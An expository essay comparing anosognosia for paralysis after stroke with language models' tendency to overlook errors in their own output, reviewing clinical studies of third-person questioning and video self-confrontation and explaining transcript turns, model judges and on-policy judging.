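# Third-person framing and self-confrontation as remedies for unawareness of one's own errors

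## Unawareness in stroke patients and in language models

Anosognosia for hemiplegia is unawareness or denial of paralysis on one side of the body after brain damage, usually to the right hemisphere, which controls the left side. A patient may insist that a motionless arm works normally, or claim to have clapped when only the right hand moved. Some patients who deny the paralysis admit it when a doctor asks how someone else would manage in their state, others when they watch a video of their own failed attempt to move, and others for a while after cold water in the ear canal has stimulated the balance organs. Similarly, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often correct an error in text presented as someone else's but leave the same error uncorrected in their own output. This comparison covers only patterns of answers and does not assume that a model has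 experiences or that the two failures share a cause.

### Babinski's patients and two neighbouring conditions

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia in 1914, from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) quotes his account of two patients with a right-hemisphere stroke and a paralysed left side who "were unaware of or seemed to be unaware" of the paralysis. His wording suggests that they may have been partly aware of it. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* (Gainotti, 2026) reports that Babinski considered this possibility, and that some of his patients had for years dreaded the paralysis they now ignored, which made a protective denial at least plausible.

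Babinski also wondered whether the condition was specific to the right hemisphere. It can follow damage to either hemisphere, but it follows right-sided damage more often. The lesions mostly involve the posterior parietal cortex, the frontal cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain.

Many of these patients also have neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space, most often the left. Gainotti cites patients with both conditions who still denied the weakness when examiners showed them the limb on the right, where their attention was intact. This suggests that patients don't deny the paralysis simply because they never look at the arm. Less often, patients also have somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one's own limb belongs to someone else. One patient in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Besharati, Forkel and colleagues,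 2014) believed that her left arm was her friend's.

### The interview and the 0 to 3 scale

Examiners diagnose the condition mainly by talking to the patient. In the interview that Besharati and colleagues used, the examiner asks why the patient is in hospital and then whether the patient can move the left arm. Finally, the examiner asks the patient to touch the examiner's hand with the left hand, then asks whether the patient has done it.

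In 1986 Bisiach and colleagues turned an earlier interview of this kind into a four-point scale that is still the usual one. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) gives the wording of each score. In effect, the score reflects how much an examiner must do before the patient acknowledges the paralysis. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (*Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, 2010) applied the scale in Lausanne and Geneva to patients with a right-hemisphere stroke and a weak or paralysed left arm, at three points after the stroke. The table shows their results beside the meaning of each score.

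| Score | When the patient acknowledges the paralysis | First 3 days (50 patients) | About 1 week (44 patients) | 6 months or later (19 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In reply to a general question about complaints | 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 1 | After a specific question about the strength of the limbs | 18% | 25% | 6% |
| 2 | Only after the examiner has demonstrated it | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| 3 | Not at all | 18% | 7% | 5% |

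Researchers disagree about whether patients who score 1 on the Bisiach scale should count as unaware of their weakness. Baier and Karnath (2005), in *Incidence and diagnosis of anosognosia for hemiparesis revisited*, suspected that earlier estimates ranged from 17% to 58% because studies used different criteria, and tested 128 patients with recent strokes on the scale. They argued that only scores of 2 and 3 should count, since a patient who mentions the weak arm when asked about it may have found another symptom more pressing. In the summary by Simioni and colleagues, published rates after right-hemisphere damage run from about 10% to 32% under this stricter rule and from 13% to 58% without it. In Vocat's group, the rates under the stricter rule were 32% in the first days, 18% at a week and 5% at six months.

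### How often the condition clears by itself

The study provides weaker evidence of recovery from unawareness than the drop from 32% to 5% suggests. Although 36 patients took part in both of the first two examinations, only 19 could be seen at six months, 14 of them for the third time, and the 5% represents a single patient. Some patients had also regained their strength between examinations, including five of the 19 seen at six months, who had little paralysis left to deny. Without those five, the rate at six months is 7%, which still represents one patient.

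Re-examining patients who all had the condition at the start gives better evidence on recovery. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019) reports on 29 patients enrolled at a hospital in the Bronx, all with a right-hemisphere stroke and a score of 2 or 3. Of the 22 who were re-examined within a week, 15 (68%) acknowledged the paralysis. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (Gainotti, 2023) describes several studies that found progressive recovery within the first three months.

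The Bronx patients also show that "aware" and "unaware" are rough labels. When asked to lift or reach with the left arm, four of the 15 who had come to acknowledge the paralysis still claimed that the arm had moved. At the first examination, 13 of the 29 patients admitted that the arm had stayed still during the reaching test, although all 29 met the criteria for anosognosia. A patient can admit one failed movement and still deny the paralysis that explains it. Beccherle and colleagues also describe how a patient can answer accurately and lapse into denial shortly afterwards.

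Patients can recover awareness without treatment. If a patient denies the paralysis on Monday, receives a treatment on Wednesday and admits the paralysis on Friday, the treatment may have had no effect. Patients can also learn from repeated interviews which answers the examiner expects, so Besharati and colleagues wrote four equivalent versions of their questionnaire. Ordinary recovery is a much less likely explanation when the change comes within minutes of the remedy or when the denial has lasted for months.

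### Why speech-based interviews may miss left-hemisphere cases

In most people the left hemisphere carries language, so a stroke there that paralyses the right arm often damages speech or comprehension too. Patients who cannot follow the questions cannot take the interview, and researchers tend to leave them out. Vocat's group recruited only patients with right-hemisphere strokes because language problems would have disrupted the testing. Across the 25 studies of left-hemisphere damage that Simioni and colleagues reviewed, 145 of 640 patients were never tested for anosognosia, mostly because of language problems.

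In 2009, Cocchini and colleagues gave 42 patients with left-hemisphere damage both a spoken interview and a picture test. The picture test shows drawings of actions that need two hands or two legs, such as tying a knot. The patient marks on a visual scale how well he or she could do each action now, and the examiner compares the marks with a caregiver's. Of the 42 patients, 22 could not take the interview and 12 could not take the picture test. Among those who could take each test, the interview identified anosognosia in 10% and the picture test in 40%.

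Language probably does not account for the whole gap. The picture test differs from the interview in content as well as format, since a patient may admit to a weak arm and still overrate their ability to open a bottle. The picture test also reached ten people the interview had missed.

Unawareness of paralysis can also be studied without strokes. Before some epilepsy operations, doctors inject a barbiturate into an artery on one side of the neck, which disables one hemisphere for a few minutes and paralyses the opposite arm. In the first well-known study of awareness during this procedure, all eight patients could recall the weakness after left-sided injections, and none could after right-sided ones. Later studies found smaller differences, such as unawareness after 94% of right-sided and 86% of left-sided injections, and one found equal rates. In most of this work, unawareness is still more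 common after right-sided injections, but the difference is smaller than the spoken interview suggests.

### How a language model produces and judges text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the program takes all the text so far as input, computes a probability for every possible next token, and adds one of them to the text. The model's earlier writing therefore comes back as input in the same form as everything else in the conversation. Most systems store intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, but the program could recompute them from the text. In this sense, a model keeps no private record of having written a sentence. The only remaining clues to authorship are the sentence's position in the transcript and perhaps how predictable its wording is for that model.

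Chat systems use special markers to divide a transcript into user turns, which normally contain what the person typed, and assistant turns, which normally contain what the model wrote. These labels can be false, because whoever controls the transcript can put a sentence the model never produced into an assistant turn or paste the model's own answer into a user turn. An experimenter can therefore question a model about the same text in either turn, whereas a clinician cannot move a patient's paralysis, otherwise unchanged, to another body and repeat the question.

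A fresh session is a new conversation with an empty transcript. Nothing from an earlier conversation reaches the model unless the software carries notes over or somebody pastes in the old text. If somebody pastes in an essay the model wrote an hour ago, the model reads it like any other document.

Developers also use models as judges. They give the model a piece of work and marking instructions, then use its score or verdict in place of a human's. These judges grade benchmark answers, provide feedback for training other models, and check the actions of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The judge is often the same model that produced the work.

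Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer, typically by rewarding correct final answers. The working often contains second thoughts and corrections, so a reasoning model assesses its own text while still producing it. Findings about older models that answered immediately may therefore not apply to reasoning models.

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. A policy is the rule the program uses to pick its next action, which for a language model is its next token. In on-policy judging, a model judges work it has just generated. In off-policy judging, it judges fixed work from elsewhere, such as another model's answers or texts in which a researcher has planted mistakes. Planted mistakes are convenient because the researcher knows where they are,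 but the model might never have made them. A mistake the model did make is one that its own probabilities allowed, and it uses the same probabilities when it checks.

Diagnosing unawareness in a patient or a model requires an outside standard. The examiner can see that the patient's arm is not moving, and the experimenter has the correct answer. For a model, the diagnosis also requires proof that it can recognise the error when the error is presented differently. A model that misses the error in anyone's text lacks the skill to detect it, and changing the framing will not supply that skill.

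### Five things that a remedy can change

One can change five things about the judgement without changing the patient or the model: the person asked about, the viewpoint, the timing, the stated or implied author, and the evidence available.

In a third-person question, the examiner asks how well he himself could tie a knot if he were in the patient's present state. This changes the person being asked about. A mirror or video changes the viewpoint instead, giving patients a third-person view of their own body. A model has no body to look at, and the nearest thing to an outside view of its text is seeing that text in a different place in the transcript.

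A person can judge a movement during the attempt (online) or after it (offline). Vocat and colleagues had patients rate their performance on everyday actions with the weak arm before trying, just after, and again 15 minutes later. In the first days after the stroke, 69% overrated themselves beforehand, 54% just afterwards and 47% after the wait. At one week the figures were 52%, 53% and 55%, so patients no longer became more accurate after the attempt. The early improvement could come from distance from the attempt, fresh evidence of failure, or both, since patients who answer afterwards have both.

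Reattribution presents a model's own output as the work of another author. It can be explicit, as when a label says another model wrote the text, or implicit, as when the text simply appears in the user turn. Self-confrontation instead changes the evidence a person sees, by showing them their own failed performance. For a model, the evidence is usually an execution trace, a record of what a program or agent did when run.

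Few remedies alter only one of the five.

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Question about someone else in the patient's condition | The person asked about |
| Video of the patient's failed movement | Viewpoint, time and evidence |
| Vestibular stimulation | None of the five directly; the treatment acts on the brain |
| Moving a model's text into the user turn | Implied author, and with it the person whose mistake it would be |
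| Fresh session | Implied author, and evidence, since the earlier conversation is gone |
| Result of running a model's code | Evidence and time |

Even the third-person question is a less pure change of perspective than it appears in the table. In one common questionnaire, the examiner tells the patient that the doctors have found some paralysis and asks whether the patient agrees, which combines another person's view with expert testimony.

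The clinical studies include too few patients to separate the effects of different changes to feedback. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, found nine treatment studies since 2006, five of them single-patient reports, with 24 patients in all. They favour video replay and training in which patients analyse their own errors. They describe video feedback as both external and delayed, leaving open which property helps.

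The choice of remedy depends on why awareness returns. If delay alone restores it, a clinician need only wait and ask again. If seeing oneself from the outside restores it, a mirror should work as well as a recording. If a fresh session helps a model because the earlier conversation is gone, putting another author's name on the text will not help.

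## Asking patients about their paralysis in the third person

The simplest remedy for unawareness of paralysis is to reword the question in the third person. The examiner can ask how the examiner would manage in the patient's state, or what the physiotherapist would think of the patient's ability. The patient answers the first question by estimating another person's ability and the second by reporting another person's opinion. Because a patient can report an opinion correctly without sharing it, the two answers do not reveal the same amount about what the patient knows.

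### How well the examiner would do in the patient's condition

Marcel, Tegnér and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, assessed 64 stroke patients with paralysis on one side. Besides the usual interview, they asked the patients to estimate their current ability at tasks that need one limb and tasks that need two. The two-handed tasks are more informative, because a patient with a paralysed left arm is right to say he can lift a cup, which he can do with his right hand, but wrong to say he can clap.

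The patients estimated how well they could do the task in their present state, and how well the examiner could do it if he were in their condition. Some patients overestimated their own ability but not the examiner's. Marcel and colleagues concluded that these patients had "split awareness" of a single aspect of their paralysis, since their answers about the examiner showed knowledge that was missing from their answers about themselves.

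Besharati's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke* (2015), reports that 15% to 50% of patients with anosognosia and right-hemisphere damage judged the examiner more accurately than themselves, so at least half did not.

An invented patient, Mr Ward, illustrates the split. His left arm is completely paralysed, and he rates how well he can do each action from 0 (not at all) to 10 (as well as usual).

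| Action | Mr Ward in his present state | The examiner in Mr Ward's present state |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup with the right hand | 10 | 10 |
| Clap | 10 | 0 |
| Tie a knot | 9 | 2 |
| Unscrew a bottle | 8 | 2 |

Mr Ward gives the examiner full marks for lifting the cup and marks him down only where the left hand matters, so general pessimism about the examiner does not explain his ratings. The examiner has not mentioned a paralysed hand, so Mr Ward must have supplied that part of "your present state" himself. A patient with no knowledge of the paralysis at all would assume that an examiner in his condition had nothing wrong with him either, and should give 10s in both columns.

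General overconfidence would not produce this pattern. Marcel and colleagues also asked patients to predict how they would do on tests of short-term memory and verbal fluency. Patients unaware of their paralysis did not generally overestimate their other abilities.

They also had patients attempt three of the two-handed tasks and rate themselves again. Some did not notice that they had failed. Others noticed but soon forgot, and seemed unable to update their long-term knowledge of their own bodies. Such forgetting could partly explain why patients rate themselves and the examiner differently. A patient who rates his own knot-tying may be drawing on decades of memories of tying knots. He has no memories of the examiner being paralysed, so he has to base that rating on his own current condition.

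Patients also show partial knowledge of this kind without a rating scale. In 1988 House and Hodges showed an unaware patient photographs of people with and without motor disabilities and asked which person was most like her, and she chose someone in a wheelchair. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (2025), a review, mentions patients who deny their paralysis but avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb.

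### What the physiotherapist would say

*Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (Besharati, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 patients who had anosognosia with 17 who acknowledged their paralysis, all with right-hemisphere strokes. Besharati's thesis includes an earlier version of the work, with the procedure and scores.

In the first experiment, patients answered three general questions about their paralysis, such as whether they could move the left arm as normal. They also rated their ability to do seven actions that need both arms or both legs, including shuffling cards and climbing a ladder. Each patient answered everything twice, with a five-minute break between, once giving their own view and once saying what the physiotherapist would think if present. The order varied between patients. The answers added up to a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for greater unawareness.

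In the second experiment, the patients watched a 40-second video of a stooge acting as a paralysed patient in a wheelchair. An examiner asks the stooge to move the right arm and leg, which move, and then the left arm and leg, which stay limp. The patients then answered the same questions about the stooge, again from their own viewpoint and from the physiotherapist's.

| Judgement | Median score, patients with anosognosia | Median score, patients who acknowledged their paralysis |
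|---|---|---|
| Own paralysis, own view | 59 | 8 |
| Own paralysis, physiotherapist's view | 46 | 5 |
| Stooge's paralysis, both views together | 24 | 7.5 |

The patients with anosognosia were more accurate about themselves when they answered for the physiotherapist. The improvement was statistically reliable but modest. Their score fell by 13 points, about what one would get by lowering each of the seven action ratings by two. The 46 points they attributed to the physiotherapist were still far more than any physiotherapist would have given them, and the gap between the two groups only narrowed from 51 points to 41.

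The physiotherapist's viewpoint made no difference to patients' scores for the stooge. Besharati suspects that scores in this experiment were too low overall for a difference to show. In her thesis, she reports that patients with anosognosia were significantly less accurate about the stooge than the other patients, but in the published paper this is only a trend. The lower score for the stooge (24) than for themselves (59) is also hard to interpret, because the patients had just watched a recording of the stooge failing but had no such recording of themselves.

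A third experiment in the thesis compares self and other more directly. Patients heard or read short stories about people who had lost the use of their left side after a stroke, and had to work out what a character thought or felt. Half the stories began with "you" and half with a named person such as Peter. The 19 patients with anosognosia scored a median of 52% on the stories about someone else and 33% on the stories about themselves, while the 19 without it scored 77% on both. Of the patients with anosognosia, 15 did better on the stories about someone else and three on those about themselves.

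Some patients who are unaware of their own paralysis also fail to recognise it in other people. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran (1996) seated a stooge in a wheelchair beside three unaware patients, and two of them denied that the stooge was disabled. Moro and colleagues (2011) interviewed 11 unaware patients about themselves and about a paralysed patient of the same sex and similar age seated in front of them. Four were unaware only of their own paralysis, and seven were also unaware of the other patient's. A third-person question can reveal only what a patient is able to recognise in someone else, so it might have revealed little in those seven.

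### Failing to see from another seat

Six years before the physiotherapist experiment, *Mentalizing the body* (Besharati, Forkel and colleagues, 2016) reported that patients with anosognosia were poor at taking a third-person perspective, which looks like the opposite result. The thesis again contains an earlier version of the study, which included 15 patients with anosognosia, 15 paralysed patients without it, and 15 healthy people of similar age.

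In one task, the participant sat at a table with a tray of six transparent cups, with the experimenter opposite and a camera on the participant's right. The participant had to say how many cups were in the front row as seen from their own seat, the experimenter's seat, and the camera. In another task, participants heard everyday stories and answered questions about what the characters thought. In half the stories one of the characters was "you", and in the rest all the characters were strangers.

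| Median correct answers | Patients with anosognosia | Paralysed patients without it | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups, own seat | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cups, another position | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Stories with "you" in them | 81% | 79% | 88% |
| Stories about strangers only | 31% | 69% | 88% |

In the cup task, 13 of the 15 patients with anosognosia gave the number they could see from their own position, whichever position the experimenter asked about. Some were irritated by the task and could not understand why anyone would ask such simple questions.

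The patients still understood that other people have minds of their own. Nearly all passed standard tests in which a character holds a false belief, such as thinking an object is still in its old place because someone moved it while the character was away. In a smaller comparison of six patients from each group, those with anosognosia were no worse at mentally rotating pictures, so a problem with spatial imagery probably isn't the explanation.

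### How both results can hold

Besharati explains the conflict by distinguishing between using a viewpoint that someone supplies and adopting one spontaneously. On this explanation, patients can answer for the physiotherapist when the examiner tells them to, but would not consider the physiotherapist's view unprompted. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the experimenter in the cup task also asked patients directly what she could see, and most still answered from their own viewpoint.

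The content of the tasks probably matters more. The patients did as well as the other paralysed patients on the "you" stories, in which they had a part themselves, although these also required them to work out what somebody else was thinking. They had difficulty with stories about strangers unconnected to them. A question about what a physiotherapist thinks of the patient's own left arm is like the "you" stories. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* similarly describes the earlier deficit as one that concerns others unrelated to the self.

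The physiotherapist question may also require less calculation. Nobody had told the patients how many cups the experimenter could see, so they had to work it out. But by the time of the interview, a patient with a paralysed arm has probably heard hospital staff talk about the paralysis, and could answer the physiotherapist question partly from memory.

The scoring also differs, because answers in the cup task are either right or wrong, while a rating can move part of the way. A patient who starts from his own view and adjusts it too little towards the other person's will get the cups wrong but still lower his ratings a little when answering for the physiotherapist. The median of 46 fits such a partial adjustment. A direct test would be whether patients with the worst cup scores also change their ratings the least.

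### Seeing oneself as others do

Besharati and her co-authors use these results to argue that awareness of one's own body depends partly on mentalisation, the capacity to work out what other people think and see. People know their bodies from the inside, through sensation and the intention to move, and from the outside, through mirrors and other people's reactions. After a stroke, the inside knowledge may be wrong or out of date, and a person who can combine the two will use the outside view to correct it. Besharati and her co-authors suggested in 2016 that patients with anosognosia are less able to disengage from the first-person perspective, so what they know from the outside fails to correct what they believe from the inside. A third-person question would then help because patients would not have to make the shift in perspective on their own.

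Some of the evidence fits. Among the 15 patients in the thesis, those with more severe unawareness tended to do worse on the stories about strangers (a correlation of -0.66, where -1 is a perfect inverse relation). Severity did not correlate with scores on the cup task, but most of these patients scored at or near zero on it, so there was little variation to correlate with severity.

One problem for this account is that paralysed patients who acknowledged their paralysis also did worse than healthy people at taking another position in the cup task. A mild difficulty with other people's viewpoints is therefore not enough to produce anosognosia.

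It is also unclear whether the underlying difficulty concerns perspective. Patients who did badly on the third-person tasks also did badly on a test of holding back a response, and Besharati takes this as a sign that they struggle to suppress their own viewpoint. But she calculated these correlations over paralysed patients with and without anosognosia together. Since those with anosognosia did worse on both measures, a correlation would appear even if the two abilities were unrelated within each group.

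The brain scans are inconclusive on this question. The researchers divided each brain image into small cubes and tested, for each cube, whether patients with damage there scored worse. In 2016, poor third-person scores were associated with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus (on the lower side of the frontal lobe), the supramarginal gyrus (in the parietal lobe), and the white matter that connects frontal areas with the rest of the brain. In 2022, they were associated with damage to the middle frontal, superior temporal and supramarginal gyri, and damaged connections were more prominent in patients who had trouble judging the stooge.

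These locations are consistent with the mentalisation account. The superior temporal and supramarginal areas belong to a network that other researchers have linked to thinking about other minds, and damage to the inferior frontal gyrus can make it harder to set aside one's own view. But when Besharati mapped the severity of unawareness, she found many of the same areas. A large stroke there could impair both perspective-taking and awareness of paralysis without one causing the other. She also cautions that the groups were small and the hospital scans were low resolution.

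### Whether the answers show awareness at all

A patient who says that the physiotherapist would give him a 2 for tying knots may believe that the physiotherapist is mistaken. His answer would then be accurate even though he was unaware of his paralysis. This problem affects the 2022 experiment more than the 2004 study, since only the physiotherapist question asks for an opinion. The improvement was modest, which counts against the simplest version of the objection, that patients merely repeat what the staff have told them. Such patients should have scored near zero. But perhaps only some patients did this, which a median would hide.

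Politeness does not easily explain the split that Marcel and colleagues found. A patient may defer to a professional's judgement out of respect, which would lower the ratings he gives on the physiotherapist's behalf. But politeness should have the opposite effect on the examiner question, since it is impolite to tell a doctor that he would be unable to clap.

Patients might also know that they are paralysed but find it too humiliating to admit, and it is less humiliating to say the same of the examiner. Marcel's group found that men overestimated their ability to drive more often than women did, as one might expect if pride plays a part. Some patients also explained how they would manage two-handed tasks in bizarre ways that implied some knowledge of the problem, and one said their arm had a cold. According to Besharati, therapists have also had success with talking about painful subjects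 in the third person in confabulation, a related condition in which patients produce false memories without meaning to deceive. Besharati thinks that emotional motives may contribute in anosognosia as well.

Still, embarrassment cannot explain all the findings. Admitting that a stranger in a wheelchair is paralysed should not embarrass a patient, yet seven of Moro's 11 patients did not admit it. Nor does miscounting cups spare patients any embarrassment. Some patients in the 2004 study also failed to notice their failures as they happened, which is hard to attribute to embarrassment unless they were pretending. Pride may well widen the gap between first-person and third-person answers in patients who already have some awareness.

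The examiner question has its own difficulty, because the patient must imagine that the healthy examiner is paralyzed. A patient who loses track of the "if" will rate the examiner's actual ability and give him a 10. This mistake makes patients look less aware than they are, so it cannot have produced the split, but it could have hidden it in some patients. The share of patients who show the split ranges from 15% to 50%, which may partly reflect how many of them could keep the supposition in mind.

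A patient who doesn't know he is paralysed could also give the examiner low ratings because he misreads the question in some other way. He might take "my condition" to mean being ill and in hospital, and assume that a sick person does most things badly. Or he might think he is better with his hands than the examiner, as a retired fisherman reasonably could if asked about tying knots. One-handed tasks provide a check on both possibilities, as they did for Mr Ward. If a patient also gives the examiner a low rating for lifting a cup with the right hand, the low rating for clapping is little evidence that he knows his left hand is paralysed.

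Besharati and her colleagues varied the order of the two forms in case answering one influenced the other. Some patients therefore answered for the physiotherapist first and gave their own view after the five-minute break. If answering in the third person had a lasting effect, these patients' own ratings should have been lower. The thesis does not separate the scores by order, but the median for the patients' own view was still 59, so there is little sign that many had changed their minds.

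## Showing patients a video of their own failed movement

Third-person questions did little to change patients' own opinion of their paralysis. Video replay keeps the question in the first person but changes the evidence. An examiner films the patient trying and failing to move the paralysed arm, then plays the recording back. This self-confrontation immediately ended the first patient's denial, and she still acknowledged her paralysis a month later. Published reports describe three more patients, with less clear-cut results.

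### The first patient

*Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) summarises the case of LM, which Fotopoulou and colleagues published in 2009. LM was a 76-year-old woman whose left side was completely paralysed after a right-hemisphere stroke. She said that she could walk and clap, and she had false memories of walking around the ward and of washing and dressing herself without help. She neglected her left side and had a poor sense of where her limbs were. Tests showed some anxiety but no sign of depression.

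LM could already have learned about her paralysis from the arm itself, but she had not. Neglect alone does not explain this, because according to Besharati's thesis she kept denying the paralysis even when an examiner moved the arm to her right and demonstrated it there.

The researchers then filmed LM answering the usual interview questions, including a request to reach for the examiner's hand with her left hand. They played 90 seconds of the film back to her, so she saw her motionless arm and heard her own claims about it. Right afterwards, LM said that she had not been very realistic about her paralysis and that the video had changed her mind. Her awareness scores improved immediately and were still better four weeks later. Her scores on tests of memory and planning did not change, so a general mental recovery is unlikely to explain the improvement. Her depression score, however, rose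 above average.

LM's stroke was recent, and Fotopoulou and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out unaided recovery. But that recovery would have had to coincide with a 90-second film, so the film probably caused the change. The four weeks of awareness that followed are weaker evidence for the film's effect, because LM might have recovered by then anyway.

### Why a film might succeed where the arm had failed

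Fotopoulou and colleagues proposed two possible reasons. One is that the film gave LM a third-person view of her body, and some patients judge paralysis better in the third person. The brain also handles a body seen from outside somewhat differently from one seen through one's own eyes, which helps people tell themselves from others.

The other reason is that LM watched the film offline, when she was not trying to move. This could matter because when a person decides to raise an arm, the motor system sends a command to the muscles and also predicts how the movement should feel. A monitoring process, often called the comparator, checks the prediction against the sensations that arrive. If the arm doesn't move, the two don't match, and the person notices.

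On the motor-prediction account, patients with anosognosia still intend to move and predict the resulting sensation, but their damaged comparator does not register the mismatch between the prediction and the actual feedback. The expected sensation then masks the missing one, and the patient feels that they have moved. *Understanding motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes a monitoring system that continues to operate "by deceiving awareness". A patient watching a video is not intending to make the movement, so no expected sensation hides the stillness of the arm.

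Two experiments support parts of this account. In 2008, Fotopoulou and colleagues used a realistic prosthetic hand to control what patients saw. In some trials the patients intended to move the hand themselves, and in others they expected someone else to move it. When the hand stayed still, patients with anosognosia were more likely to perceive a movement if they had intended one. In 2012, Garbarini and colleagues asked blindfolded patients to draw lines with the right hand and circles with the paralysed left hand. Attempting the circles made the right hand's lines more oval, so the patients did intend to move the left hand. Garbarini's group tested only three patients.

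The account explains why a patient might miss a failure as it happens, but not why the patient goes on denying the paralysis between attempts. Aimola Davies, White and Davies treat these as separate problems in *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*. A patient with no feeling in the arm may never experience a failed movement but still work out from other evidence that the arm is paralysed, while another may feel every failure and never form a lasting belief that the arm is paralysed. A video can give patients evidence of failures they did not experience, but it may do little for those who experience their failures without forming a lasting belief from them.

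LM had looked at her arm directly and had watched a film, which differ in both viewpoint and timing. Separating the two explanations also requires testing a live third-person view and a delayed first-person view.

| Viewpoint | During the attempt | After the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own | Looking at the arm | Replay from a camera worn on the patient's head |
| From outside | A mirror, or a live picture from a camera opposite | Replay from a camera opposite |

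Besharati proposes comparing a mirror with a video, which would show whether the outside viewpoint is enough without the delay. A replay from the patient's own viewpoint would show whether delay is enough by itself.

The comparison between mirror and video needs two further controls. A camera facing the patient puts the paralysed left arm on the right of the picture, the side a patient with left neglect sees best. A mirror leaves the arm on the left, so it could fail because of neglect. Reversing the video image would remove this difference. The video also plays back the patient's false claims, whereas a mirror shows only the body. Playing the video without sound would show how much hearing those claims contributes.

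### What mirrors have shown

The best-known mirror experiment concerns ownership of a limb rather than its ability to move. In 2011, Fotopoulou and colleagues reported on two patients with somatoparaphrenia who tended to say that their left arm belonged to someone else when they looked at it directly. The patients were much more likely to accept the arm as their own when they saw it in a mirror, but the change lasted only while they were looking in the mirror.

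This result shows that an outside view can change a belief about the body without any delay. It doesn't settle the question for paralysis, because a patient can identify an arm without trying to move it, and so without any intention or expected sensation that could mask anything. D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2017), in *Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia*, also note that patients can have anosognosia without disowning the limb, or disown the limb without having anosognosia.

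Kim and colleagues searched for mirror therapy in their 2025 review, but none of the nine treatment studies they included tested it. No one therefore appears to have made the comparison Besharati proposed.

### Two more patients

In 2015, Besharati and colleagues reported on two more patients, ED and FG, whose cases also form a chapter of Besharati's thesis. The researchers kept the basic procedure but adapted it to each patient. Both patients watched a two-minute film on a laptop placed slightly to their right to reduce the effect of neglect. The examiner first checked that they recognised themselves and could tell left from right in the picture.

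A week after her stroke, ED, an 88-year-old retired factory worker, accepted her doctors' word that she had had one but insisted that she could move her arm and walk. Besharati measured her unawareness with a ten-point interview, on which a comparison group of unaware patients had averaged 5.6 and a group of aware patients 1. The examiner asked about her arm and leg separately.

| Days after the stroke | Limb | Score before the film | Score after the film |
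|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Arm | 8 | 4.5 |
| 20 | Arm | Between 5.6 and 7 | 1 |
| 21 | Arm | 5 | No film |
| 41 | Arm | 0 | No film |
| 41 | Leg | Above 7 | 4 |
| 42 | Leg | 6 | 4 |
| 57 | Leg | 5 | 1 |
| 58 | Arm | 0 | No film |
| 58 | Leg | 1 | No film |

ED's unawareness score fell after every film but usually rose partway back by the next session. By day 41 she fully acknowledged that her arm was paralysed but still claimed that she could walk. She blamed the bars on her bed and the chair for keeping her there. Her answers about her leg improved only after the examiner added footage of her legs.

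The leg is a rough control for the arm. If ED had just learned from repeated interviews which answers the examiner wanted, or if her thinking had become clearer in general, her answers about the leg should also have improved. However, her arm score fell from 5 to 0 over nearly three weeks in which nobody showed her a film. The films may have started a change that then continued, or she may have recovered without their help.

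FG's case is better evidence against unaided recovery. He was a 70-year-old retired builder who still denied his paralysis almost three months after his stroke. He complained only of pain in his back, neck and shoulders, and said he used a wheelchair to help the nurses take him to appointments. Three assessments over 17 days, the last on the day of the film, showed no significant change.

In the film, the examiner asked FG to move his left arm, and he moved the right one. When he watched this a week later, he at first avoided looking at the screen, then looked back and forth between it and his left hand. The examiner paused the film after a scene in which FG mentioned only his back and neck pain, and asked whether he agreed. FG said, "I have to admit, the weakness is very bad." He understood what the film showed but still did not fully apply it to himself. When the examiner asked afterwards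 whether he could lift his left leg, he replied, "Yes, I can, but in the video the leg did not move."

His ratings of what he could do with his left hand, or with both hands, improved that day and kept improving over the next three weeks. The change for two-handed actions became statistically reliable only in the last two assessments, 14 and 24 days after the film. In a separate 23-question interview, his unaware answers fell from 20 before the film to 8 two weeks after it. His neglect did not improve, so better attention to the left side probably doesn't explain the change.

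Half an hour after watching the film of himself, FG watched one of another paralysed man of about his age who acknowledged his paralysis. FG saw at once that the man could not move, and rated the man's abilities more accurately than his own. Either film could have contributed to FG's later progress. In a 2012 study of insight in schizophrenia, David and colleagues showed 21 patients a film of themselves and 19 a film of an actor with the same symptoms. Insight improved in both groups, with no clear difference between them. If the same holds for paralysis, patients may not need to see themselves.

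ED's unawareness was most persistent for walking, and FG's ratings of actions that need both legs did not improve reliably. Besharati suggests that patients in hospital have fewer chances to discover that they cannot walk, and that losing the ability to walk is harder to accept. House and Hodges described an 89-year-old woman who rated the strength of her left hand at zero out of ten and her left leg at two, but insisted that she could climb the stairs if the staff would let her.

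### Admissions that do not last

A video needs to work better than an ordinary bedside demonstration, which already persuades some patients for a short time. In 1981, Willanger and colleagues questioned 55 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, and 25 did not report their paralysis. The examiners then had these 25 try to move the limb. Eleven admitted that they could not move it or had difficulty, but the admission usually did not last. The other 14 still denied the paralysis after at least three demonstrations.

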